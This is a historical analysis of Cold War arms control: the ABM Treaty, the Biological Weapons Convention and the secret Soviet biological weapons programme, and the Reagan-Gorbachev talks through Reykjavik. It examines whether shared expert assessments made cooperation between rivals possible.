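The strongest security case for the claim is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972. Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The treaty limited each country to two sites for these missiles, later reduced to one, so that neither could defend its whole territory.

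By the early 1960s, American strategists and scientists had developed a theory of stable deterrence, which held that two rivals are both safer if neither can escape retaliation. This gave a country a reason to promise not to defend itself against missiles. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200 of them. If one launches everything, 800 get through, so the defence provides little protection. But if one side strikes first and destroys 850 of the other's warheads before launch, only 150 are left, and the attacker's defence can stop them all. Each side therefore has a reason to strike first in a crisis, and to build more warheads in calmer times to overwhelm the other's defence.

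Emanuel Adler argued in 1992, in the same journal issue that Haas introduced, that this theory produced the treaty. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theory rather than experience to judge what would start or prevent one. An American epistemic community supplied the theory, the US government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and the Soviet Union then learned it from the Americans. Adler's experts were therefore a national group whose ideas spread abroad, not an international network that agreed from the start.

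At a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for limits on missile defence, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea. In April 1970, however, the Soviets accepted low limits in principle almost as soon as the Americans proposed them.

One way the theory could work is through unofficial meetings between scientists. Rani Martin's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022) examines the evidence for this, most of which comes from the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. The Pugwash conferences had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American case against missile defence, but later that year, after further informal meetings, he was more sympathetic. Two Americans who met him before and after thought that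 the meetings had changed his mind. Soviet scientists who attended the conferences also had personal and institutional ties to the small group of leaders who decided on the treaty. The Soviet government later used the American argument in public and in private talks.

This is fairly good evidence that Americans persuaded some Soviet scientists, but the evidence that those scientists then persuaded the leadership is much weaker. Martin notes that very few records show scientists appealing directly to leaders, which may reflect Soviet secrecy. Soviet officials might also have repeated the American argument only because this was convenient when negotiating with Americans. Kubbig (1998) credits the Pugwash scientists with breaking the ice between the superpowers but also finds that historical sources show the conferences' limits.

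Martin considers two explanations about equally likely. Soviet leaders may still have had some hope that missile defences would work, in which case the scientists' warnings probably mattered. Or they may have decided that the technology was hopeless, so they could give it up, losing almost nothing, and get the arms agreement they wanted with Washington.

### Signing for different reasons

American intelligence analysts later doubted that Moscow had ever accepted the theory. Their estimates from the 1970s, described in Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), held that the Soviet Union rejected American ideas of strategic stability and did not want a lasting relationship based on mutual destruction. These estimates are not neutral evidence, because they were influenced by "Team B", a panel formed in 1976 to provide an alternative to the official assessments. Team B's conclusions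 suited people who wanted a larger American arsenal.

Nearly all the former Soviet officials interviewed in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* recalled believing that the United States was preparing to strike first, and they did not consider the nuclear balance stable. One reason was that American missile silos looked poorly protected and stood close together, so they seemed useful only for a first strike. Yet by the late 1960s the Soviets accepted that nuclear weapons could deter an attack. The theory of stable deterrence also requires a government to believe that its own vulnerability makes everyone safer, and the interviews do not show that the Soviets believed this.

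Fear may partly explain the cooperation that Adler attributes to theory. In a declassified document published by The Black Vault, General Danilevich describes a secret war model that Brezhnev saw in the early 1970s. It predicted 80 million Soviet deaths and the loss of 85 percent of the country's industry. Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev was visibly terrified and needed reassurance that the exercise would not launch a real missile. A leader that frightened would hardly need American strategists to tell him that nuclear war was a shared danger, though the exercise may have come too late to influence the treaty.

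The American side was no more united. Most histories of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the treaty, assumed that Washington wanted stability. In *Negotiating Primacy*, Cameron (2025) describes recent scholars who think American policy was far more competitive. One is John Maurer, whose article *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) traces the treaty through the Nixon administration.

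In early 1969 Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted missile defences. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, they proposed a system called Safeguard to stop small or accidental attacks and protect American missile silos. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviets could build. But the State Department and the government's arms control agency believed missile defences were destabilising and wanted to ban them.

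The plan called for 12 Safeguard sites, but in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the first stage, and only the vice president's vote saved it. Laird and Packard concluded that they would get two sites at most for the time being, so they began to support a strict treaty, which would limit the Soviets to what Congress would allow the United States. The arms control agency supported strict limits because it thought they would prevent war. The two groups therefore agreed on a proposal even though they had different views of what missile defence was for.

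Laird and Packard regretted this when Congress seemed willing to pay for more sites. In 1971 American negotiators demanded four sites for every Soviet one, then two for one, before Nixon settled for equal numbers. The treaty still gave the Pentagon much of what it wanted. It allowed some testing, although a complete ban would have been easier to verify, and it allowed laboratory research on more advanced defences. It also let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, a clause Soviet negotiators considered unnecessary. In his book on SALT, Maurer argues that a central American aim was to steer the nuclear competition towards areas where the United States had an advantage.

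If Maurer is right, experts may have helped bring about the treaty by limiting what the United States could build, whether or not they persuaded anyone in Moscow. Adler's account does not emphasise this. By the late 1960s many American experts publicly condemned missile defence, which probably strengthened opposition in Congress, as did the cost. That opposition gave Laird and Packard a reason to want a treaty.

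Maurer has much better evidence on Washington than on Moscow. He calls the evidence on Soviet motives limited and mixed, although he sees some reason to think Soviet leaders also wanted a margin of superiority. So Adler could still be right that American ideas made Soviet leaders more willing to sign. The stronger claim, that the two governments needed a shared theory of deterrence before they could agree, looks doubtful, because even the two main camps in the American government did not share one.

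It is also unclear how much the ABM Treaty changed. Both countries built far less missile defence than its supporters wanted, and they accepted those limits for decades. But Congress might have kept the American system small anyway, and the Soviets may have given up a technology they no longer believed in. The United States left the treaty in 2002, using the withdrawal clause that Pentagon officials had insisted on thirty years earlier.

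## The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, about six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty. It bans weapons that spread disease and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapon. By then Soviet leaders had decided to build a much larger biological weapons programme, which they ran in secret for about twenty years.

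The two governments saw these weapons very differently by 1972. The question is whether Moscow cheated because of that difference or because nobody could check its compliance.

### A ban without inspectors

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but states could still build them. The Soviet Union also considered itself free to use them against anyone who used them first. In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty that would ban biological weapons altogether, without waiting for agreement on chemical ones. The Soviet Union wanted to deal with both together, and its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, was still discussing a joint ban with the Americans in 1969.

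In March 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons and negotiated the final wording with the United States. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary from the University of Maryland, the two governments removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. The verification provisions were limited, because Britain had mainly proposed that the United Nations investigate complaints, not that inspectors visit laboratories regularly.

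The convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. States may keep germs for medicine or protection, in types and quantities that suit those purposes, so whether a flask of anthrax breaks the treaty depends largely on its owner's intent. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

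| Date | The treaty | The Soviet programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Britain proposes a separate ban | The existing programme is making little progress |
| November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons | |
| 1969–1971 | Moscow accepts a separate ban (March 1971) | Leaders decide to build a larger programme |
| April 1972 | Governments sign | Expansion is beginning |
| 1971–1973 | | Secret decrees create Biopreparat, a civilian front |
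| 26 March 1975 | The treaty enters into force | The programme now breaks international law |
| 1979 | | Anthrax escapes from a military plant in Sverdlovsk |
| 1989 | | A defector describes the programme to Britain |
| 1992 | Russia promises Britain and the United States access to its sites | President Boris Yeltsin admits the programme and orders it to stop |

### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

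The American decision began in April 1969, when Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons. According to the National Security Archive, he did so partly because he expected public criticism of them. He also told his staff to stop using the abbreviation "CBW", which lumped chemical warfare together with biological research. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a catalogue of the official papers, shows that the review took about six months and produced a 51-page report.

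The president's science advisers recommended giving up biological weapons, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, also pressed for restraint. In September 1969 he privately circulated a paper on the Geneva Protocol, which is included in the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*.

Nixon told the public that the effects of biological weapons were unpredictable and might be uncontrollable. There were also military objections, since germs take days to make anyone ill and depend on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons are also cheap, so a country with a huge nuclear arsenal had good reason to discourage poorer countries from acquiring them.

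*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the US programme had just "reached fruition" after 25 years of work. The judgement that its weapons lacked military usefulness therefore did not mean that they had failed. It was based on what the United States needed, and a country with different needs could accept the same science and reach a different conclusion.

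Chemical warfare seems to have been a harder part of the review than biological weapons. The National Security Council spent most of its meeting on 18 November 1969 on chemical warfare, including the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. A week later Nixon renounced biological weapons, limited research to defence and backed the aims of the British draft. In February 1970 he extended the renunciation to toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Meselson had circulated a paper on toxins the month before.

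There is much less evidence of what Nixon's advisers thought the Soviet Union was doing. The CIA director, Richard Helms, briefed the November meeting on Soviet chemical and biological weapons, but the Office of the Historian did not publish the briefing. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas found that American intelligence on the Soviet programme was thin before 1972 and often of dubious value for the rest of the decade, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of their 2012 book. Nixon did not make his decision conditional on Soviet restraint, so he didn't need Moscow to share his assessment of the weapons, and he didn't even need to know what Moscow thought of them.

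### How Moscow came to want more

The Soviet documents are still secret, so Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructed the decision to approve the programme from interviews with former weapons scientists, their memoirs, Russian journalism and other researchers' interviews with Soviet military planners. The scientists knew what they had worked on, but even the managers among them lacked the clearance to know why the leadership had approved it.

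The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since about 1928, but by the late 1960s it was stagnating. Under Stalin and Khrushchev, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded the state to suppress genetics, and the damage to Soviet biology outlasted his fall in 1964. Many senior officers also thought that nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the later programme, said the military command had considered closing the earlier one.

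For a short time around 1969, many senior people in both militaries had a similarly low opinion of biological weapons. This was the closest the two sides came to a shared assessment, and it did not come from experts meeting or exchanging evidence.

Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov did the most to change the Soviet view. Ovchinnikov, a politically ambitious biochemist, saw that Western laboratories were learning to move genes between organisms and feared that Soviet biology would never catch up. Smirnov ran the weapons programme and wanted to save it. They now had a new argument for the doubters in the Ministry of Defence. Genetic engineering might make plague resistant to antibiotics, for example, or smallpox deadlier than the natural disease.

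Ovchinnikov reportedly put the case to the Communist Party's Central Committee in a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, who later defected to Britain. He had never read the memorandum but knew of it from friends in the Academy of Sciences. In another story, Ovchinnikov said that the party would refuse to pay for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas does not know whether Ovchinnikov really said this, but several former colleagues agreed that Ovchinnikov cared less about weapons than about money and influence for his science.

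This is close to the process Haas described, but here a specialist's advice helped restart an arms programme instead of helping governments cooperate. Some former Soviet weapons scientists said the programme had already expanded in the 1950s mainly because an article and a book by the American bacteriologist Theodor Rosebury convinced Soviet officials that such weapons would work. Even if Adler is right that American theories made Moscow more willing to limit missile defence, Rosebury's influence suggests that shared knowledge can also make a weapon more attractive.

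How the Soviet military planned to use the new weapons is uncertain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* describes a two-part doctrine. In a total war, the Soviet Union would have used contagious diseases such as smallpox and plague against cities, alongside nuclear weapons. Other germs, many of them meant to disable rather than kill, were intended for military targets 100 to 150 kilometres behind the front. The scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed gave similar accounts, and many named China as a target, but Zilinskas calls their accounts educated conjectures. The word "biological" never appears in the collection of interviews with Soviet planners that he drew on.

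### Did Moscow think Washington was cheating?

At briefings, the KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. All the former scientists interviewed on this point attended such briefings. Some found the message crude, but officers with no other source of information may well have believed it.

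The United States had helped create this suspicion. In the late 1960s it ran a deception campaign that falsely suggested it had a hidden biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". In 1970 an American army journal led with an article on "ethnic weapons", germs or chemicals that would harm only some populations. A Soviet officer could easily have taken the article for official policy, because his own country's military journals would hardly have printed such a piece without approval.

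Openness did little to reassure Soviet officials. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. He complained that the visit was superficial, and a reporter from the journal *Science* wondered whether his delegation suspected that the weapons work was continuing elsewhere. It is hard to see what would have satisfied them, since an empty laboratory does not prove that the work has stopped, and Soviet officials claimed that it had moved to universities or drug companies.

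But suspicion cannot be the whole explanation. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the Soviet intelligence services must have known that the Americans had destroyed their weapons. Military intelligence also habitually exaggerated American capabilities to the General Staff, which helped the generals get money for new arms. Some of the people who said Washington was cheating probably knew it was not, and Smirnov had every reason to repeat the claim.

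### Why sign at all?

No document explains why Moscow accepted a separate biological treaty in March 1971. It is also unclear whether Moscow had already decided to expand its programme by then. The Maryland summary dates the Central Committee's approval to the very end of 1971, while Zilinskas says only that the decision came between 1969 and 1971.

It matters a good deal whether the Soviet Union expanded its programme before or after agreeing to the treaty. If the expansion came first, Soviet diplomats were offering a treaty that at least part of their government already intended to break. If the treaty came first, Soviet leaders may have held something like the American view that the weapons were nearly worthless when they agreed to give them up, and Ovchinnikov and Smirnov soon persuaded them otherwise.

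The treaty was useful to Moscow in either case. Relations with Washington were improving, and Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union needed Western credits, farm products and technology for a while, but would continue massive military programmes. Signing also carried little risk, because the treaty provided no way to catch violators. The treaty may even have made a secret programme more valuable, because if other states gave up biological weapons and stopped worrying about them, they would be badly prepared against the one state that kept them.

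It is also possible that nobody in Moscow weighed the treaty against the programme. The programme was extremely secret even by Soviet standards, and very few officials were cleared to know about it. The diplomats may not have known about the programme they were agreeing to give up, in which case the question of what "the Soviet Union" intended has no good answer.

### The size of the programme and how it came out

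The new programme centred on Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Zilinskas dates the secret order to create it to 1971, while NTI attributes it to a decree that Brezhnev issued in 1973. They may be describing different stages of the same process.

NTI cites estimates that the whole programme employed about 65,000 people. Biopreparat had 30,000 to 40,000 of them, the Ministry of Defence about 15,000, and the Ministry of Agriculture about 10,000, who worked on diseases of crops and livestock. The programme is thought to have cost 100 to 200 million roubles a year at its height. It is also thought to have produced tens to hundreds of tons of anthrax, plague and smallpox annually, and to have turned about a dozen diseases into weapons for use against people.

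The usual total of 65,000 people is the top of the range, since the three parts add up to between 55,000 and 65,000. For 65,000 people, the budget comes to about 1,500 to 3,100 roubles each, roughly what an average Soviet worker earned in a year, which would leave almost nothing for buildings and equipment. Either the budget is incomplete or many of the people counted spent their time on other work, such as the real medicines Biopreparat also made. Much of the detail comes from one man, Biopreparat's former deputy director Ken Alibek, who defected in 1992. Outside experts have disputed his claim that the Red Army used tularemia, a bacterial disease, against German troops at Stalingrad. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that Soviet engineers never completed a system for delivering germs by intercontinental missile. Even so, those who have studied the programme agree that it was the largest ever.

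Western governments had suspected a Soviet programme before the treaty entered into force but could not prove it. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. At least 77 people fell ill and between 66 and 68 died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American and British intelligence had already listed the plant as a possible weapons site and doubted this explanation. The dispute lasted until 1992, when Russia let in a team of Western scientists led by Meselson, who concluded that the spores had come from the plant.

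The British and Americans learned from Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, that they had badly underestimated the programme. They pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to close it, and the two sides began visiting each other's laboratories. The Soviets denied everything during visits to their own sites and, after visiting American ones, accused the United States of cheating. Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the weapons work to stop. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits, but they never settled terms for access to Russian military laboratories, and the process ended in 1996. Russia has since withdrawn the admission, and its official position is that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

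### What kind of cooperation was it?

By the time they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States and the Soviet Union had no shared assessment of what biological weapons were worth. Washington had decided that they added little to its security, while Moscow had decided, or was about to decide, that a new generation of them could add a lot. The Soviet Union then did the opposite of what it had promised. By Raustiala's standard, which is whether a rule moves behaviour in the intended direction, the treaty failed with the one superpower whose behaviour it needed to change. It is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that cooperation requires consensus.

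A second reading is that the treaty bound only states that had already lost interest in biological weapons. This fits the United States and Britain, which had both given up their programmes before the signing. The depth of cooperation was therefore close to zero, at least on the day they signed. If Domaradskij is right that the Soviet generals were thinking of closing their programme, this reading nearly fitted the Soviet Union too. With a few years' difference in the politics of Soviet biology, everyone might have obeyed the treaty and political scientists might now cite it as a success, although it would have changed states' behaviour just as little.

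The third possibility, that the rivals only signed the treaty, fits the United States and the Soviet Union best, but it slightly overstates the case. Nixon's renunciation was a presidential decision that a successor could have reversed. Once the treaty was in force, reversing it would have broken international law, and the United States did not return to biological weapons even after it learned about the Soviet programme. Nobody can say how much the treaty contributed to this restraint, since the weapons were still of little use to the United States.

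The treaty may also have unintentionally limited the Soviet programme, because a country cannot deter anyone with a weapon it must deny having. Biological weapons were confined to a small, secret part of the Soviet military, and most of the officers who would have had to plan around them did not know they existed. After 1989, the treaty also let Britain and the United States accuse Moscow of breaking its own promise, which was a stronger complaint than objecting to its research. These effects were real, but small compared with an illegal programme that had tens of thousands of staff.

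### Disagreement or missing inspections?

Soviet cheating might still support the weaker claim that a shared assessment makes compliance more likely. If Soviet leaders had continued to believe that biological weapons were useless, they would have had no reason to fund them secretly. American leaders did believe this, and the United States complied without inspections.

The lack of inspections alone doesn't easily explain why the Soviet Union built a huge illegal programme and the United States did not, since neither country was inspected. The two governments also differed in how much they valued the weapons and how easily they could hide a programme. An American president who wanted to restart production would have had to worry about exposure by Congress, newspapers or scientists, while the Soviet government had much less to fear from such scrutiny.

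Soviet and American scientists agreed that plague and smallpox kill people, and that was why Smirnov wanted them. Agreement that a weapon is dangerous gives a government reason to want its own stock as well as to fear its rival's. Agreement that biological weapons brought no military advantage might have kept Moscow to the treaty, but that judgement depends on strategy, nuclear arsenals and neighbours as well as on biology. With a hostile China along a border of more than 4,000 kilometres, Soviet planners could in good faith have reached a different conclusion from Nixon's.

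Inspections would have addressed the other part of the problem, that each side had to guess what the other was doing. In the earlier model of two armed rivals, a secret arsenal was so valuable that only a detection rate above 80 percent would deter cheating. The Soviet leadership could reasonably have expected a much lower risk of detection. Serious public doubts arose only after a laboratory accident, and they were confirmed only when a defector came forward.

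But the model also depends on the honest state ending its cooperation once it discovers the cheating. If it goes on showing restraint regardless, the cheating state keeps the whole benefit, and no detection rate is high enough to deter it. The United States was close to that position. It had given up biological weapons because it didn't want them, which made the treaty easy to sign but also meant that a threat to build them again would not have been very believable. It could have punished the Soviet Union in other ways, such as holding back trade or other arms agreements, but for that it needed firmer proof than it had for most of the period.

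Inspectors also probably wouldn't have found enough evidence. American inspectors at Soviet missile bases under the 1987 treaty could count missiles, but an inspector at Biopreparat would have seen fermenters that could make either vaccines or anthrax, and would have had to judge what they were for. The visits of the early 1990s went badly even with a defector's account as a guide.

If Britain and the United States had insisted on inspections in 1971, there would probably have been no treaty, because the Soviet Union had already resisted inspections in the test ban talks.

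Moscow probably broke the convention because it valued biological weapons differently from Washington, and probably got away with it because compliance was not verified. The case therefore gives the weaker claim some support, but only for consensus about a weapon's usefulness. Even that support is uncertain, because Ovchinnikov may have promoted the weapons mainly to get funding for biology. If so, more money for the Academy of Sciences might have done more for compliance than any meeting of Soviet and American experts.

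### Fifty years without verification

After the Soviet collapse, governments tried to add the verification measures that the convention lacked. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol under which states would declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept some visits and submit to investigation if another state accused them. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose its defensive research and the secrets of its drug companies.

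Both parts of that argument have some force, since a visit too brief to reveal a weapons programme may still be long enough to reveal a commercial process. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment and methods serve both medicine and weapons. There has never been a consensus on what inspectors could detect, and governments could not limit the ban to activities that were easy to monitor, as they did with nuclear tests in 1963.

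In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification among the group's seven subjects.

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump then unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This seemed to reverse more than twenty years of American policy, and Russia called the idea "brilliant".

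Very little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a long-standing observer of the talks, found that neither the White House nor the State Department had published a plan. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea when the group met in December. Instead, on 15 December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno and officials from three other departments held a lunchtime event in Geneva. DiNanno said AI could help states to complete their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for DNA. He thought it might one day support verification, but he didn't mention AI when he discussed verification itself in his last paragraph.

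Those uses may be worthwhile, but none of them addresses the problem that Petrovsky's tour exposed in 1972. Software that searches publications, shipments and DNA orders could show inspectors where to look, but it would depend on data that a secret military laboratory would not supply. A government that distrusted American officials would also have little reason to trust an American system. Fluegel reports that the specialists disagree about how useful AI would be, but that none of them expects it to solve the problem by itself.

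Russia's enthusiasm was also limited. The convention's members opened their annual meeting on the same day as DiNanno's event, but it ended after a day because Russia blocked the agenda. The working group had also not finished its report and had to continue into 2026.

By August 2026 delegates had made progress on a body to review scientific developments, but they still disagreed about export controls on biological materials and equipment, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They had five negotiating days left. On 27 August the convention's support staff circulated a seventh revision of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

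The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that delegates were still discussing "a path towards strengthening compliance and verification", and its summary of the main proposals did not include an AI verification system. If delegates agreed on the report, it would go to a review conference in 2027, but that agreement would not start inspections. The version under discussion in December 2025 proposed another working group to develop verification measures, which might or might not be legally binding.

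## Reagan, Gorbachev and the treaties of 1987 and 1991

The secret Soviet biological programme was still running when Moscow and Washington made their most far-reaching nuclear agreements. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missile, and in 1991 to cut their long-range arsenals by roughly half. Their experts still did not agree about nuclear weapons, but US President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, both wanted to abolish them, unlike nearly all of their senior advisers.

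### A president who rejected deterrence

Fischer reports in *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces* that Reagan called for the elimination of nuclear weapons about 150 times before he left office. Few people saw him as a supporter of disarmament, because he had announced $1.5 trillion of military spending over four years after taking office in January 1981. He thought nuclear weapons were immoral because they targeted civilians, and he feared an accident. He also rejected the theory behind the ABM Treaty, that both sides are safer if neither can escape retaliation.

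Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, date these views to Reagan's years in Hollywood. In 1979 he visited the bunker in Colorado from which the US military watched for missile attacks. When he asked what one large Soviet missile would do to it, the commanding general said it would "blow us away".

Many politicians say they want a world without nuclear weapons, so it matters what Reagan said in private. Wilson (2025), in *Power and Peril in Reagan’s Last Cold War Chapter*, recalls being sceptical when he first read that Reagan was an abolitionist. The documents he then spent years compiling for the government's official collection on the subject convinced him. Minutes of a December 1984 meeting, for example, record the president's goal as "the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

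Reagan's advisers tried to change his mind. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig persuaded him not to send the Soviet leader a letter about abolition, which Haig considered naive. In late 1983 Haig's successor, George Shultz, wrote a paper defending deterrence, but he conceded that it made little impression.

Reagan kept the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) secret from most of his government until he announced it in March 1983. It was a research programme on space-based weapons, such as lasers, that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Shultz learned of it two days before the public did. Reagan reasoned that missiles would be worthless once both sides could stop them, so he repeatedly offered to share the technology with Moscow. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was the only senior adviser who backed SDI enthusiastically, and even he told Reagan that the idea of sharing it frightened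 him.

Reagan had already made a more limited proposal, the zero option, in November 1981. He offered to cancel the planned deployment of American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles, including the new SS-20. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner, writing in Boston Review, some American officials backed the offer because they were sure Moscow would refuse. Richard Perle, the assistant defense secretary who devised it, recalled that Weinberger hesitated because he feared the Soviets would accept. The Soviets called the offer a propaganda ploy, but in 1987 they signed a treaty based on it.

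### What the experts disputed

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze much of the northern hemisphere, an effect they called nuclear winter. Soviet modellers reached similar results. In 1986 two American climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, used a more detailed model and found much milder cooling. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the early models had been a strong stimulus to act, so the science may have influenced him. But scientists still disputed the size of the effect when he and Reagan signed the 1987 treaty, and none of the treaty's terms depended on it. This fits Barrett's finding that uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be does little harm to cooperation.

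Experts also disagreed about whether missile defence could work. Soviet scientists had considered a space-based laser system in the late 1970s and knew the difficulties. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* lists countermeasures they thought would defeat SDI, such as decoys, spinning missiles and faster-burning rockets. Many Americans agreed that the technology did not exist, but Weinberger's Defense Department was spending billions on it. The department also ran a programme to feed Moscow false information about SDI, as a later defense secretary confirmed, so Soviet analysts had good reason to distrust American data.

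The deepest dispute was over deterrence. Most Western officials believed that nuclear weapons had kept the peace since 1945, while Reagan and Gorbachev thought that relying on them would eventually end in disaster. Forty years without a nuclear war were consistent with both views, because a policy with a 1 percent chance of failing each year would still have about a two-in-three chance of lasting that long.

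Despite this, Reagan and Gorbachev declared at their first meeting, in Geneva in November 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had used the line in a radio address in April 1982, more than a year before Sagan published on nuclear winter. The statement needed no new science, only what physicists and doctors had known about nuclear explosions for decades.

This was a shared threat assessment, but it had very little content. Believers in deterrence could sign it, since deterrence works only if attacking is suicidal, and so could abolitionists and people who wanted to build a missile shield. Reagan had been saying it for more than three years while he expanded the American arsenal, and it did not specify what either government should give up.

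### Gorbachev's plan for the year 2000

On 14 January 1986 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan with a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by the end of the century, and he announced it publicly the next day. Over five to eight years, the superpowers would halve their strategic weapons, meaning those that could reach the other's territory, and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. From 1990 Britain, France and China would join by freezing their arsenals, and all five countries would give up nuclear testing and short-range weapons. Starting in 1995, they would destroy their remaining nuclear weapons. The plan would also ban weapons in space, which ruled out SDI.

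The Soviet officials who drafted the plan did not expect Washington to accept it. According to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016), they mainly wanted a strong negotiating position and a propaganda success. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, reasoned that if the Americans agreed, the Soviet Union would benefit from its larger conventional forces. Gorbachev took the plan seriously. His spokesman later said that Gorbachev had "trapped" his generals into supporting deep cuts, because they had proposed them. Both superpowers had now offered to eliminate weapons on the advice of people who expected a refusal, although both leaders were sincere about the offers.

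Reagan asked why they should wait until 2000. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the American arms control agency, told him that the plan was "largely propaganda". Perle called a world without nuclear weapons "a total delusion". He did not want the National Security Council to discuss the plan, because Reagan might then order officials to work out how to do it. Shultz, who had defended deterrence to Reagan two years earlier, told his department's arms control specialists that the president disagreed with them and they had better start thinking about abolition.

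Reagan's enthusiasm was limited. He resented having only a day's notice before Gorbachev went public, and showed it by no longer handwriting his letters to him for a while. When he replied on 22 February, he took up only the medium-range missiles. Gorbachev concluded that Washington had dismissed the rest.

In April 1986 an explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant released over 400 times as much radioactive material as the Hiroshima bomb. "Just a puff and we can all feel what nuclear war would be like", Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Hunt and Reynolds think the accident made him much more determined, though it didn't settle any scientific argument about nuclear war.

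### Two days in Reykjavik

Gorbachev suggested a quick meeting, and he and Reagan met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. The Americans expected little. Reagan's staff advised him that to learn what Gorbachev wanted, he would have to "smoke him out".

Instead, Gorbachev opened by offering to halve strategic weapons and remove all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. He also accepted on-site inspection and dropped his demand to count British and French weapons. Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, called it the best Soviet proposal in 25 years. In return, Gorbachev wanted both sides to promise to stay in the 1972 ABM Treaty for at least ten years and to keep research on space weapons inside laboratories.

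Nitze and Akhromeyev worked through the night. The Soviets first wanted to halve each category of strategic weapon, which would have left whichever side was ahead in a category still ahead. The two sides eventually agreed on equal limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. Shultz writes in his memoir (*What Really Happened at Reykjavik*) that this was made possible by a rule counting each bomber as one warhead, however many gravity bombs or short-range missiles it carried. The next morning, the leaders agreed to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe and to keep 100 warheads each elsewhere.

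They spent the final afternoon comparing two texts:

| | Soviet text | Last American text |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaving the ABM Treaty** | Not for ten years | Not for ten years |
| **Research on missile defence** | No testing of space weapons outside laboratories | Whatever the ABM Treaty permits |
| **Years 1–5** | Halve strategic arms | Halve strategic arms |
| **Years 6–10** | Eliminate the remaining strategic arms, including bombers | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
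| **After year 10** | Negotiate about what to do next | Either side may deploy defences unless they agree otherwise |

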